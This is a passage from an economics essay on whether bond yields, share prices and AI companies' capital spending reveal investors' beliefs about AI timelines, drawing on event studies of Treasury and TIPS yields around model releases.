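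The thirty-year rate is more relevant, but what it implies about AI depends on what it would have been without AI. With σ at 1, impatience of 1% and ordinary growth of 2%, the Ramsey rule gives a real rate of 3%. The actual rate was 1.6%, so something outside the rule was holding it down. Economists usually point to ageing populations and heavy saving in emerging economies. If those forces would have kept the rate at 1%, the other 0.6 points could have reflected a chance of about 16% that an extreme outcome would arrive by the end of 2052. If they would have kept it at zero, where it had been in March, that chance could have been 38%.

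The low rates of January 2023 were good evidence that investors were not convinced transformative AI was coming, but only weak evidence that they saw no serious chance of it. The evidence was stronger for the next ten years. Even if the ten-year rate would otherwise have been zero, a rate of 1.6% implies that investors put the chance at about 15% at most.

### Rates have risen since

Halperin told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that thirty-year real rates had risen by about a percentage point since the post. Anyone who thought the market was wrong and followed the post's advice to bet on higher rates would have made money, but that does not mean they were right about AI.

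Much of the rise in real rates came too early for AI to be an obvious cause. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) collects estimates of the natural rate, or r\*, the real short-term interest rate that economists expect once temporary shocks to the economy have faded. Surveys of forecasters, the Federal Reserve's own projections, a macroeconomic model and four models based on bond prices all show a long fall before the pandemic and a rise since, of about one percentage point on most measures. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. In the bond-price models, most of it came between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022.

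Yields climbed again in 2026. The ordinary ten-year yield was about 4.3% early in the year and 4.5% in early summer, according to Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026). The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reported that at the start of October the ten-year yield reached 5.34%, its highest since 2002, and the thirty-year yield reached 5.69%.

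Yields fell back in mid-October and again in late November. The thirty-year yield was 5.23% on 25 November, after eight straight days of decline, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026). The ten-year yield was down to 4.85% by 28 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration* (2026), but was back at 5.06% by 3 December, according to the same site's *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs* (2026).

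Real yields account for most of this. State Street, an asset manager, puts the ten-year real yield at −1.1% in mid-2021 and about 1.9% in April 2026. By October it was about 2.9%, the highest in more than a decade, and on 2 December it was still 2.91%. The line that Chow and colleagues fitted in 2023 would now predict growth of about 4% a year for the next decade, well above the 2.5% that the median economist expected in the survey by Karger and colleagues. But the Ramsey rule also gives almost exactly 2.91% for growth of 2% with no AI.

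### Inflation and oil

The thirty-year yield hit its low for the year on 27 February, the day before the US-Israeli war on Iran began. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz raised oil prices. By April, US producer prices were rising at 6% a year and consumer prices at nearly 4%, according to *Rates Spark* (2026), a commentary from the Dutch bank ING.

Ordinary and real yields both rose by about one percentage point, and the gap between them was roughly 2.4 points in spring and again in October. If investors had only come to expect more inflation over the next ten years, ordinary yields would have risen and real yields would not have changed. ING's strategists noticed this pattern earlier in the year and warned, in Investment Officer's *Treasuries Lose Their Anchor as Real Yields Break Higher*, that yields might stay high even if the strait reopened.

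Inflation can still raise real yields indirectly, through tighter monetary policy, and Halperin explains most of the rise after the pandemic this way. That explanation fits late November less well, because long-term yields fell just as the Federal Reserve was preparing to raise short-term rates, according to *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower* (Tiarsmith, 2026).

### Public deficits

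A government that borrows more has to offer higher interest rates to attract more lenders, who may also want extra compensation if they doubt its finances. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, argues that this is the main cause of higher long-term yields. He finds that the gap between the US government's spending and income is large by historical standards, while the gap for companies is far smaller than it was in the technology boom of the early 2000s.

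Yields hardly moved in early November, when AI shares fell sharply and investors began to worry about tighter rules for data centres. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) argues that yields should have dropped then if AI investment had been pushing them up.

In a similar episode three weeks earlier, yields moved in the opposite direction. On 15 October the ten-year yield fell by nine basis points and the thirty-year by ten, despite two reports of higher inflation than investors had expected. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) links the fall to worries about AI. Two market scares with opposite results are too little evidence to settle the matter.

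Interest-rate swaps offer a better way to check whether doubts about US finances pushed up Treasury yields. In a swap, two parties exchange a fixed rate for whatever the overnight rate turns out to be, so neither has to lend to the government for ten years. ING calculated at the end of 2025 that ten-year Treasury yields were 40 basis points above the equivalent swap rate, and it attributed the gap to the deficit. If doubts about US finances had caused the whole one-point rise in yields in 2026, the gap should have grown to about 140 basis points. A smaller change would not entirely rule out deficits as a cause, since heavy government borrowing can use up savings and raise every interest rate, including swap rates.

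Christensen and Rudebusch studied yields around news events and attribute about 20% of the rise in r* between 2020 and September 2025 to fiscal news, an estimate they think is probably too high. The Treasury may also have distorted the signal in August 2026 by buying back more long-term bonds than investors expected. Brooks and others saw this as an attempt to hold yields down.

### Borrowing by AI companies

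Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued about $160 billion of dollar bonds in the first nine months of 2026, equal to a fifth of what the Treasury raised by selling bonds of ten years or more. Economists at AMRO, a research body that monitors East Asian economies, examined 14 of these companies' bond issues since January 2023. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that the ten-year Treasury yield rose 3.8 basis points more on announcement days than on other days, and the real yield rose 3.1 basis points more.

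If none of these effects faded, the 14 announcements together would have added about half a percentage point. The effects may well have faded, since yields can drift back once investors have absorbed the new bonds. But investors often see large deals coming, so part of the effect may arrive before the announcement and be left out of this total.

MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) gives a reason to expect AI companies' borrowing to raise Treasury yields less in future. Their bonds push up Treasury yields most when investors treat the two as near substitutes. Since late 2025, investors have demanded a larger premium to hold many of these companies' bonds, which makes them less like Treasuries.

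### Expectations of growth

Only the last explanation matters for AI timelines. In early October, ING's strategists estimated that AI accounted for about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, less than inflation or deficits. They attributed about 70% of AI's share to expectations of faster productivity growth and about 25% to AI companies' debt.

Applying ING's split to the ten-year yield's rise from 4.3% to 5.34% attributes about 21 basis points to AI, including 15 from expected productivity. At the historical coefficient of 0.53, those 15 basis points would correspond to roughly 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. KfW (2026), a German state-owned bank, cites estimates of that size from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and Goldman Sachs. If ING is right, investors expect AI to be useful but not necessarily transformative.

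The ten-year real yield reached 4% in the dot-com era, more than a percentage point above its level in October, according to ING, which nevertheless considers the productivity story "arguably" stronger now. US growth averaged less than 2% a year over the ten years after that peak. Investors can be wrong about a technology, and even a real yield of 4% would be too low to distinguish hopes for transformative AI from hopes for another internet.

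Experts disagree about both the direction and the size of AI's effect on interest rates. A Reuters columnist argues that a long productivity surge is raising estimates of the neutral rate. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has raised his estimate modestly for this reason. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, thinks AI will hold down inflation by lowering costs, which would allow lower rates for some time. In a February poll by the Clark Center at the University of Chicago, described in Robeco's *Divergent*, nearly 60% of economists expected AI's effect on the neutral rate to be negligible.

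### Which timelines fit the same rise

Between April and October, the ten-year real yield rose by about one percentage point. The implications for investors' timelines depend entirely on what caused the rise. The probability in the table comes from the formula for extreme outcomes, and the growth figures are based on the assumption that one extra percentage point of growth raises real rates by between half a percentage point and a full percentage point.

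| Cause of a one-point rise in the ten-year real yield | What investors would have come to believe about AI |
|---|---|
| Extinction or limitless abundance | The chance of one or the other by 2036 has gone from zero to about 10% |
| Faster but ordinary growth | AI will add one to two points to annual growth for a decade |
| ING's mixture of causes | AI will add 0.1 to 0.3 points to annual growth |
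| AI companies' borrowing | The companies will probably repay their debts |
| Deficits, inflation or oil | Nothing new |

Several causes can also move the yield in opposite directions at the same time. For example, deficits might have pushed it up by 1.5 percentage points over the summer while investors' growing doubts about AI pulled it down by half a point. The yield would still have risen by a point, and an official who saw only that rise could mistake longer timelines for shorter ones.

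Comparing bonds of different lengths narrows the possibilities a little. If investors had decided there was a 10% chance of an extreme outcome before 2036 and no extra chance afterwards, the ten-year yield would have risen by about 1.05 percentage points and the thirty-year yield by only 0.35. Instead, the yields on ordinary ten-year and thirty-year bonds both rose by about one percentage point between early 2026 and October, so the rise does not look like a sudden switch to short timelines.

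An equal rise at both maturities would be consistent with an added extinction risk of about 1% a year for the next thirty years. It would be equally consistent with investors coming to expect tighter monetary policy for decades, or wanting more compensation for lending to a government with large deficits. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that he knew of no definitive way to tell why rates had risen. He suggested checking whether other prices, such as chipmakers' share prices, had moved as they should if AI were the reason.

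## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

The ten-year real yield depends on deficits, oil prices, monetary policy and investors' beliefs about AI, so its level alone doesn't isolate the effect of those beliefs. An event study avoids much of this problem by measuring only how yields change around dates when news about AI arrived. If large deficits have held yields up for years, they do so by about the same amount the day before a model's release as the day after, so subtracting one yield from the other removes their effect. New information about deficits may arrive in the same week, but unless it tends to coincide with model releases, it will raise yields around some releases and lower them around others, and most of its effect will cancel out in the average.

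This works well only with many releases. Suppose the ten-year yield moves by about 6 basis points on a typical day for reasons unrelated to AI. Over the 31 trading days centred on a release, those moves would typically produce a net change of about 33 basis points. Averaging across thirty separate releases would reduce that noise to about 6 basis points. An AI effect of 10 basis points per release would then be only moderately larger than the noise, and an effect of 3 would be too small to distinguish from it.

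### Yields around thirty releases

Andrews and Farboodi used 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major update to its main AI model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They chose these four companies because their models most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They focused on government bonds because share prices also depend on companies' expected profits.

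Treasury yields fell on average around the releases, by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. TIPS yields also fell, although the Ramsey rule predicts a rise on news of faster growth.

Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Investors may have heard about some models early, because outsiders often test them in advance. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used windows that start 15 or 30 trading days before each release and end the same number of days after it. These windows would miss part of the effect of any news that leaked earlier. But the early fall in yields may also be unrelated to the release, and longer windows allow more unrelated news to affect the result.

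Long windows also overlap. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so with windows of 30 trading days on each side, a typical trading day that year fell within roughly four of them. A simple average would count the same yield change four times. To avoid this, Andrews and Farboodi estimated

Δyₜ = Σ_τ Σⱼ αⱼ · 1{t = τ + j} + εₜ

where Δyₜ is the change in the yield on day t, τ stands for each release date, and j counts trading days from the release. The term in braces equals 1 if day t is j days from release τ, and 0 otherwise. So αⱼ is the typical change in the yield j days from a release, and εₜ is the effect of everything else. If a day comes two days after one release and nine days before another, its yield change counts towards α₂ and α₋₉ together. Adding up all the αs gives the total change over the window.

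The method fully solves the problem only if every release has the same effect, but investors surely learned more from GPT-4 than from GPT-4.1. Andrews and Farboodi accept this and argue that an imperfect correction is better than none.

### Whether the falls could be chance

Andrews and Farboodi ran two main tests of whether chance could explain the falls. In the permutation test, they replaced the real release dates with random ones, keeping the number in each calendar year the same, and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases have no effect and their timing within a year is random.

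Release dates may not be random, because a company may rush to release a model when a competitor releases one. In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro one day after xAI released Grok 4.1. The time-shift test allows for this by keeping the real dates and sliding the whole record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It assumes instead that daily yield changes follow the same statistical pattern throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to leave out every release after 7 July 2025.

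They examined many maturities of both ordinary Treasuries and TIPS, which makes it more likely that some would show an effect by chance. The p-values in the table correct for this, and each covers all the maturities together. The "faster" and "slower" groups separate the releases by whether they seemed good or bad news about the speed of AI progress.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days each side | Permutation, 30 days each side | Time shift, 15 days each side | Time shift, 30 days each side |
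|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases, only one of the four p-values is below 0.05, the usual threshold in research. Andrews and Farboodi explain that doubling the smaller of a test's two p-values gives an overall p-value for that test. This is 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. If this were the only evidence, I would not put much weight on it.

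### Good and bad news about progress

The evidence is stronger for releases around which forecasters came to expect advanced AI sooner. Andrews and Farboodi classified the releases using Metaculus, where more than 1,900 people have forecast when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on several tests of knowledge. They called a release "faster" if the median forecast moved earlier in the weeks around it, and "slower" if the forecast moved later. Yields fell substantially around the 17 faster releases. The changes around the 13 slower ones were smaller and not statistically significant.

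They also ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then compared the two rankings. For ten-year TIPS, the rankings had a strong correlation of 0.61 over the shorter window, and yields tended to fall more when forecasters brought their dates forward more. The corrected p-value for all the bonds was 0.003 over the shorter window but 0.441 over the longer one.

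The link with Metaculus makes coincidence less likely, because bond yields would have had to fall by chance around the same releases as the forecasts shifted. But Andrews and Farboodi measured both yields and forecasts over several weeks, so some other event could have moved both. The study also counts some nearly simultaneous releases as separate events. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, so their windows share almost all the same days.

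Slower progress did not raise yields, as it should have if faster progress lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the "slower" releases contained some good news about AI. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the faster releases and 0.5 points around the slower ones. Nearly all of those increases came in 2022 and 2023, because the probability was already above 95% by late 2023, so they provide little evidence about the releases of 2025.

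The falls around faster releases survived several other checks. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and Claude 1 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, which may also have moved bond yields. Leaving out any single date made little difference to the size of the effect. Leaving out certain pairs or groups of three made it statistically insignificant, but yields still fell. Andrews and Farboodi also controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. When they used the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and technology conferences for comparison instead of random dates, long-term yields still fell significantly more around the faster releases.

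I find the 2025 results the most reassuring. The early version of the study mostly covered releases in 2023 and 2024, so the pattern could have been an accident of those two years. Yields also fell around the 2025 releases, which came at a faster pace, although there were only nine of them.

### Open models and the choice of dates

The four companies keep their main models closed, so customers can use them but not download them. Other developers, including Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have mostly released open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Björkegren (2026) compared 24 closed releases with 23 open ones in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*.

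Thirty-year Treasury yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower 15 trading days after a closed release than 15 days before it. After an open release, they were 11 to 15 basis points higher. The p-value for the difference was below 0.01. TIPS yields followed the same pattern but moved less, falling 7 to 10 basis points after closed releases and rising 7 to 9 after open ones. When Björkegren combined all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

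This difference is hard to explain if yields respond only to how soon powerful AI will arrive. Metaculus forecasts moved by similar amounts around both kinds of release, so yields should have moved in the same direction. Open models tend to be less advanced, and many come from Chinese companies, but neither fact explained the difference.

One possible reason is that open models let many more companies build their own AI products, and those companies may borrow to do it. Investors may also expect the profits from closed models to go to a few large firms and the benefits of open ones to spread more widely. Björkegren does not choose between these explanations. The rises after open releases are less certain than the falls after closed ones, because in some tests the rises were hard to distinguish from the ordinary trend in yields.

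Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in how yields moved between releases that brought forecasts forward and releases that pushed them back. This appears to contradict Andrews and Farboodi, but Björkegren's result combines open and closed models, which could hide an effect that exists only for closed ones. Among closed releases alone, yields seemed to fall more when forecasts moved earlier, though the estimate is very imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 open releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their list, yields still fell around the faster releases, but the evidence was weaker.

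The results therefore depend on which releases a researcher includes, and the effects of open and closed models are hard to separate. DeepSeek released its open R1 model on 20 January 2025, and Nvidia's shares plunged a week later. OpenAI released its closed o3-mini model on 31 January. Both earlier events fall inside the 15-day window around o3-mini's release, so a study of closed models would still include the market's reaction to an open one.

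### Shorter windows and the natural rate

Christensen and Rudebusch used much shorter windows, from the day before each release to the day after. They took their list of releases from Andrews and Farboodi but ended it in September 2025, which left 26 dates. They also corrected the date for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Andrews and Farboodi had dated it to 30 January 2025, but Google's records show that it came out on 11 December 2024.

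A short window leaves less time for unrelated news to affect yields. Christensen and Rudebusch also argue that investors with money at stake have good reason to react quickly. But a three-day window misses reactions to anything that leaked a week earlier or that investors took a month to understand. Both approaches show falling yields, which is useful because their weaknesses are opposite.

Christensen and Rudebusch examined whether AI news could explain the rise in the natural rate, r*. They used four daily estimates of r*, each from a model designed to separate the real short-term rates investors expect five to ten years ahead from the premiums they demand for holding bonds. Each estimate rose by 96 to 147 basis points from its low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. On the days around AI releases, each fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points.

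All of the rise in r* therefore happened on other days. That counts against reading the higher interest rates of the 2020s as a sign of shorter AI timelines. But investors also learn about AI from company earnings, plans for data centres and rumours. The AMRO economists found that yields rose on days when AI companies announced large bond issues, so AI could have pushed rates up at times that a study of model releases would miss. Christensen and Rudebusch checked whether investors waited for Federal Reserve meetings to respond to such news, but r* fell around those meetings as well.

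The fall in r* accounts for less than half of the fall in yields. TIPS yields for the same future period, five to ten years ahead, fell by about 63 basis points over the windows (the average daily change multiplied by 75 trading days), while the r* estimates fell by 28 on average. If the models are right, the rest came from smaller premiums, which are not forecasts of growth or interest rates. An official who read the whole fall as a change in investors' expectations would then overstate that change by a factor of more than two.

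### Lower growth or less danger

In the simplest theory, which treats the economy as one household, yields can fall because investors expect less growth, are less sure about growth, or see a smaller chance of extinction or limitless abundance. Andrews and Farboodi used bonds of different maturities to test the role of uncertainty. If investors became less sure about the long-run growth rate, the range of possible outcomes would widen every year, so interest rates for distant years would fall more than rates for nearer ones. Instead, rates for periods starting ten years ahead fell by about 10 basis points per release regardless of how long the periods were, so uncertainty seems to explain very little of the fall in yields.

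If lower expected growth explains the whole fall, and σ in the Ramsey rule is 0.5, each release reduced expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. If a smaller chance of an extreme outcome explains it, each release reduced the annual probability of that outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, investors would have cut their long-run growth forecasts by 1.47 percentage points, or their estimate of the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points.

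Both totals are hard to believe. A cut of 1.47 points would remove most of the growth that rich countries normally expect, yet the median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues still predicted 2.5% a year. The annual probability of an extreme outcome could fall by 2.93 points only if it started at least that high. In Andrews and Farboodi's model this probability applies from ten years ahead, so investors in late 2022 would have had to see at least a 45% chance of extinction or limitless abundance between 2032 and 2052. That belief alone would have added about two percentage points to the thirty-year real yield, which was only 1.6% at the end of 2022.

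A smaller chance of an extreme outcome also cannot fully explain the fall in yields. It would not change the relative prices of two bonds with the same maturity, but ordinary Treasury bonds gained more than TIPS at maturities of nine years or more. Investors may also have come to expect lower inflation, which would explain this gap. Reduced fear of extinction could therefore still account for part of the fall in real yields.

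Farboodi told MIT Sloan that it was unclear why investors had lowered their growth expectations in response to better AI models. One possible reason, she said, is that people expect AI to disrupt the labour market.

An official who treats high yields as a sign of short timelines could misread these falls. If yields fell because investors saw less danger of extinction, the official would correctly conclude that investors thought an extreme outcome less likely. But concluding that AI progress had slowed would be a mistake, since yields fell when forecasters thought it had sped up. If yields fell because investors expected AI to damage people's livelihoods, the official would think AI was further away just as investors were starting to worry about its effects.

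### AI profits and saving

In Maresca's 2026 model, workers' fears about their income push yields down even as growth speeds up. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), Caballero looks instead at the people who gain.

The owners of AI capital in his model value wealth for its own sake, so they save more as they get richer. In the long run, the interest rate is

R = ρ/(1 + θW)

where ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they care about being wealthy. Suppose ρ is 4% and θW is 1, so that the interest rate is 2%. If AI doubled the owners' wealth, θW would be 2 and the rate would fall to 1.3%.

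In the July 2026 version of the model, optimism about AI first sets off an investment boom, and companies' demand for money pushes the interest rate up. The rate falls only after companies have built a large stock of AI capital. If optimism fades too early, the boom collapses and the economy returns to where it started.

A boom followed by a period of low rates fits the bond data poorly. Thirty-year yields could fall during the boom because they also cover the later low rates, but yields on short bonds should rise. Andrews and Farboodi found that TIPS yields fell around faster releases at every maturity, with the largest falls at the short end.

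If Caballero is right about the long run, the official's rule would fail in a different way. Yields would be high while companies built AI infrastructure, which would suggest short timelines. They would be low once AI had taken over much of the economy's work, and an official who looked only at yields might then think transformative AI was far away.

### Safer government debt

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) quantifies how AI could make US government debt safer, starting from estimates by the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses the federal budget for Congress. If productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government would collect $572 billion less in revenue but save only $43 billion on programmes such as pensions and health care. Faster growth would have the opposite effect, leaving the government with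 much more money to repay its lenders.

They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion. If investors fully took this into account, yields on ordinary Treasury bonds would fall by about 70 basis points. Across 17 earlier AI releases, the ten-year yield fell by an average of 9 basis points in a fifteen-day window. On these figures, a release could cause such a fall by adding only about 0.01 percentage points to expected growth, which is far more plausible than the changes in belief that the simplest theory requires.

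The 70 basis points may be much too high. *Can Treasury Markets Add and Subtract?* (2025), by Roberto Gómez-Cram, Kung and Lustig, measures how yields respond when the Congressional Budget Office publishes the cost of proposed laws. It found that a lasting increase in the deficit of 1% of GDP raises the ten-year yield by 6.75 basis points. If lower deficits have an equal and opposite effect, yields would fall 9 basis points only if investors expected a single AI release to cut the deficit by about 1.3% of GDP. Extra growth of 0.1 percentage points would save less than 0.2% of GDP a year over the first decade, though the savings would keep growing after that.

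The government might not save the money either. Kung, Lustig and Paron point out that Congress cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s. A Brookings working paper, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, lists other ways the fiscal gain could disappear. AI might help people live longer and collect benefits for longer, put people out of work, or shift income from wages to profits, which could lower the average tax rate.

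Andrews and Farboodi checked whether investors thought the US government had become less likely to default. The price of five-year default insurance showed no clear response to AI releases, even though five-year yields fell. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the US government could remain very unlikely to default while its bonds became less risky in other ways. Kung, Lustig and Paron expect most of the fall in yields to come from lower inflation and a smaller premium for holding long-term bonds. Lower inflation would not explain why TIPS yields fell, but a smaller premium could. Christensen and Rudebusch's results suggest that premiums did shrink, though the fall in r* would still need another explanation.

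If yields fall after model releases mainly because investors expect better public finances, an official who reads high yields as a sign of short timelines would have the relationship backwards. A strong new model would raise expected growth, make government debt safer and lower yields, and the official would conclude that AI was progressing more slowly. Comparing Treasury yields with swap rates might reveal the mistake.

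### Reversing the rule

An official who treated lower yields as a sign of shorter timelines could be misled. Yields fell around closed model releases from 2022 to 2025 but rose around open ones, so whether this reading was right would depend on who was making progress. It would also fail if investors became seriously afraid of extinction, which should push yields up.

Yields can also fall on bad news about AI. In mid-October 2026, investors worried about slower revenue growth at Anthropic and a fall in the price of bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. That week, the ten-year yield fell by about 17 basis points and the Nasdaq-100 share index dropped 5.5%, according to Long Yue (2026), in the Chinese-language *10-Year Yield Plunges 17 Basis Points in a Single Week*. Investors bought government bonds for safety, and funds that had bet on higher yields had to buy bonds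 to close their positions, which pushed yields down further.

That one-week fall was bigger than the average fall around a major AI release. An official who saw only the yield could not have told whether AI companies had made a breakthrough or run into trouble.

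## What chip shares and other AI stocks show

Share prices might help an official tell a breakthrough from a setback, because a breakthrough should raise the profits investors expect from AI companies and a setback should lower them. But share prices are harder to interpret than bond prices. A Treasury bond promises fixed payments, whereas a share entitles its owner to part of whatever profits the company pays out for as long as it lasts. Its price therefore depends on how large those profits will be and who will keep them, as well as on interest rates.

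### Faster growth can lower share prices

Investors discount future profits, which means they count a dollar next year as worth less than a dollar today. If a company's payments to shareholders grow at a steady rate g forever, its share price is

P = D/(k − g)

where D is next year's payment and k is the discount rate, made up of the real interest rate and a premium for risk. Faster growth makes the payments larger, which raises the price. Under the Ramsey rule it also raises the real interest rate, which lowers the price.

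Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $1 a share next year and will grow in line with the economy. Impatience is 1%, as before, and the risk premium is 4 percentage points. Investors then learn that the economy will grow by 5% a year instead of 2%.

| Elasticity of intertemporal substitution (σ) | Discount rate before | Discount rate after | Share price before | Share price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
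| 0.5 | 9% | 15% | $14.29 | $10 |
| 1 | 7% | 10% | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | 6% | 7.5% | $25 | $40 |

The same good news lowers the price by 30%, leaves it unchanged or raises it by 60%, depending on how willing people are to let their spending vary over time. If σ is below 1, the interest rate has to rise by more than the growth rate, so share prices fall. (Chow and colleagues state this condition the wrong way round, though the example they give is right.)

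Economists disagree about which row is realistic. Macroeconomists often set σ below 1, while finance researchers usually set it above 1. Chow and colleagues cite a study of mortgage borrowers that put σ at 0.1, and at that value the same news would cause a 54% fall. But a σ of 0.1 would also imply a real interest rate of 21% when growth is an ordinary 2%, far above what bonds pay.

An AI company's profits could grow much faster than the economy, so its shares could rise while others fell. But with σ at 0.5, a chipmaker's payments to shareholders would have to rise by 43% just to keep its share price unchanged.

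### Who would keep the profits

In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to their original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish called the attempt "simply futile". Their main reason is that extinction would make every share worthless.

Suppose a share would be worth $100 without transformative AI, $300 if AI arrived and went well, and nothing if AI caused extinction. Investors think there is a 30% chance that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. If they expect it to cause extinction in a third of those cases, the share is worth $130, ignoring interest and how much they would value money once rich. If they expect extinction in two-thirds of those cases, the share is worth $100, the same as if they expected no transformative AI at all.

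AI companies might also fail to profit even if AI went well. If several sold equally good systems, they would have to cut prices to keep customers, who would get most of the gains. A company's AI can hurt its older business too. Alphabet's shares fell 13% on 29 October 2026, their worst day on record. Lang and Uberti (2026), in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*, attributed the fall to slower growth in Google's search advertising, partly because people were using its AI mode.

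Governments could take the profits too. Chow and colleagues think a state would very plausibly try to nationalise a company that developed transformative AI, to spread the benefits. If investors expected AI to triple a company's profits and the government to tax away two-thirds of the total, the share price would not move. An official might then wrongly conclude that investors did not expect transformative AI.

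Some of the most important companies may not have publicly traded shares. In 2023 Chow and colleagues gave the example of OpenAI, whose success would not show up in any share index. This objection is weaker now. Anthropic's shares were trading at about $80 on 24 November 2026, valuing the company at about $1.06 trillion, according to a headline in National Business Daily's Chinese-language *US Chip Stocks Extend Losses* (2026).

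### Comparing AI shares with other shares

A commenter on the forum post suggested comparing AI shares with other shares to cancel out the effect of the discount rate. Suppose σ is 0.5, growth rises from 2% to 5%, and an AI company's payments double. Its share price rises from $14.29 to $20, while an ordinary company's falls from $14.29 to $10. The ratio of the AI share's price to the other's doubles from 1 to 2, and it would double for any value of σ.

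Alchian made the same kind of comparison in 1954 between lithium producers and producers of other metals. The method works best when both companies expect their profits at similar times. If most of an AI company's profits are decades away, a rise in interest rates will lower its share price more than a supermarket's.

Another commenter gave a reason to trust shares more than bonds. Professional traders earn money by picking shares that will do well, but nobody pays them to tell clients that the world may end and they should spend their savings. If this is right, well-informed traders could move AI shares long before ordinary savers changed their plans and moved interest rates, which would give governments earlier warning.

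However, comparing shares does little to reveal fear of extinction, because extinction would spare no company. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, by contrast, investors could distinguish between companies because a nuclear strike on one city would have spared others. Chow and colleagues cite a study of the crisis in which shares fell further if the company's headquarters was more exposed to Soviet missiles.

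There is also no record of what AI shares would be worth if nobody expected transformative AI. One commenter noted that Nvidia was worth $400 billion, but that nobody could tell how much of this came from hopes of an AI boom. Changes in the ratio are therefore more useful than its level, as with bond yields.

A broad technology index could fall because AI was progressing faster than expected, since it includes both companies that sell AI and companies that AI threatens. In early February 2026, software shares in one widely held fund lost almost $1 trillion of value in seven days because investors feared that AI would replace the companies' products (Fortune, 2026). Comparing chipmakers with software companies would avoid some of this confusion.

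### What AI companies' spending implies

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate the smallest rise in AI's productivity that would justify what companies are investing. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 come to $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate about $1.1 trillion for 2027. Spending this much would lose money unless AI became much more productive.

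In their model, a company wants equipment in proportion to its productivity. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that spending in 2022 only replaced what wore out, so the companies began with equipment worth $620 billion. Spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. The factor by which productivity must have risen is

(2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.7

The 0.75 is the fraction of the original equipment that survives the first year. Dividing by 1.75 accounts for the cost of replacing a quarter of the new, larger stock in each of the next three years.

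That increase alone would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then suppose a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. If both jumps happened, AI would add 58 points to GDP by 2030.

Those dates and probabilities are assumptions. The model uses 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, and the paper cites the wide range of existing forecasts in support. The spending figures show only how large a jump managers think has already happened. If a government took its AI timeline from this model, that timeline would mostly reflect the forecasters' uncertainty.

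For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use share prices. In May 2026, S&P 500 companies paid dividends equal to 1.06% of their share prices. Adding a risk premium of 5 percentage points to the thirty-year TIPS yield of 2.7% gives a discount rate of about 8%. The share price formula implies that dividends will grow by about 7% a year. In their model, that growth requires a 4% chance each year of another jump in productivity.

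The result depends heavily on the risk premium, which nobody can observe directly. If it were 3 points instead of 5, the implied dividend growth would be about 5% a year and the implied annual chance of a jump would be about 3%. Dividends also exclude share buybacks, and including them would lower the implied growth in total profits.

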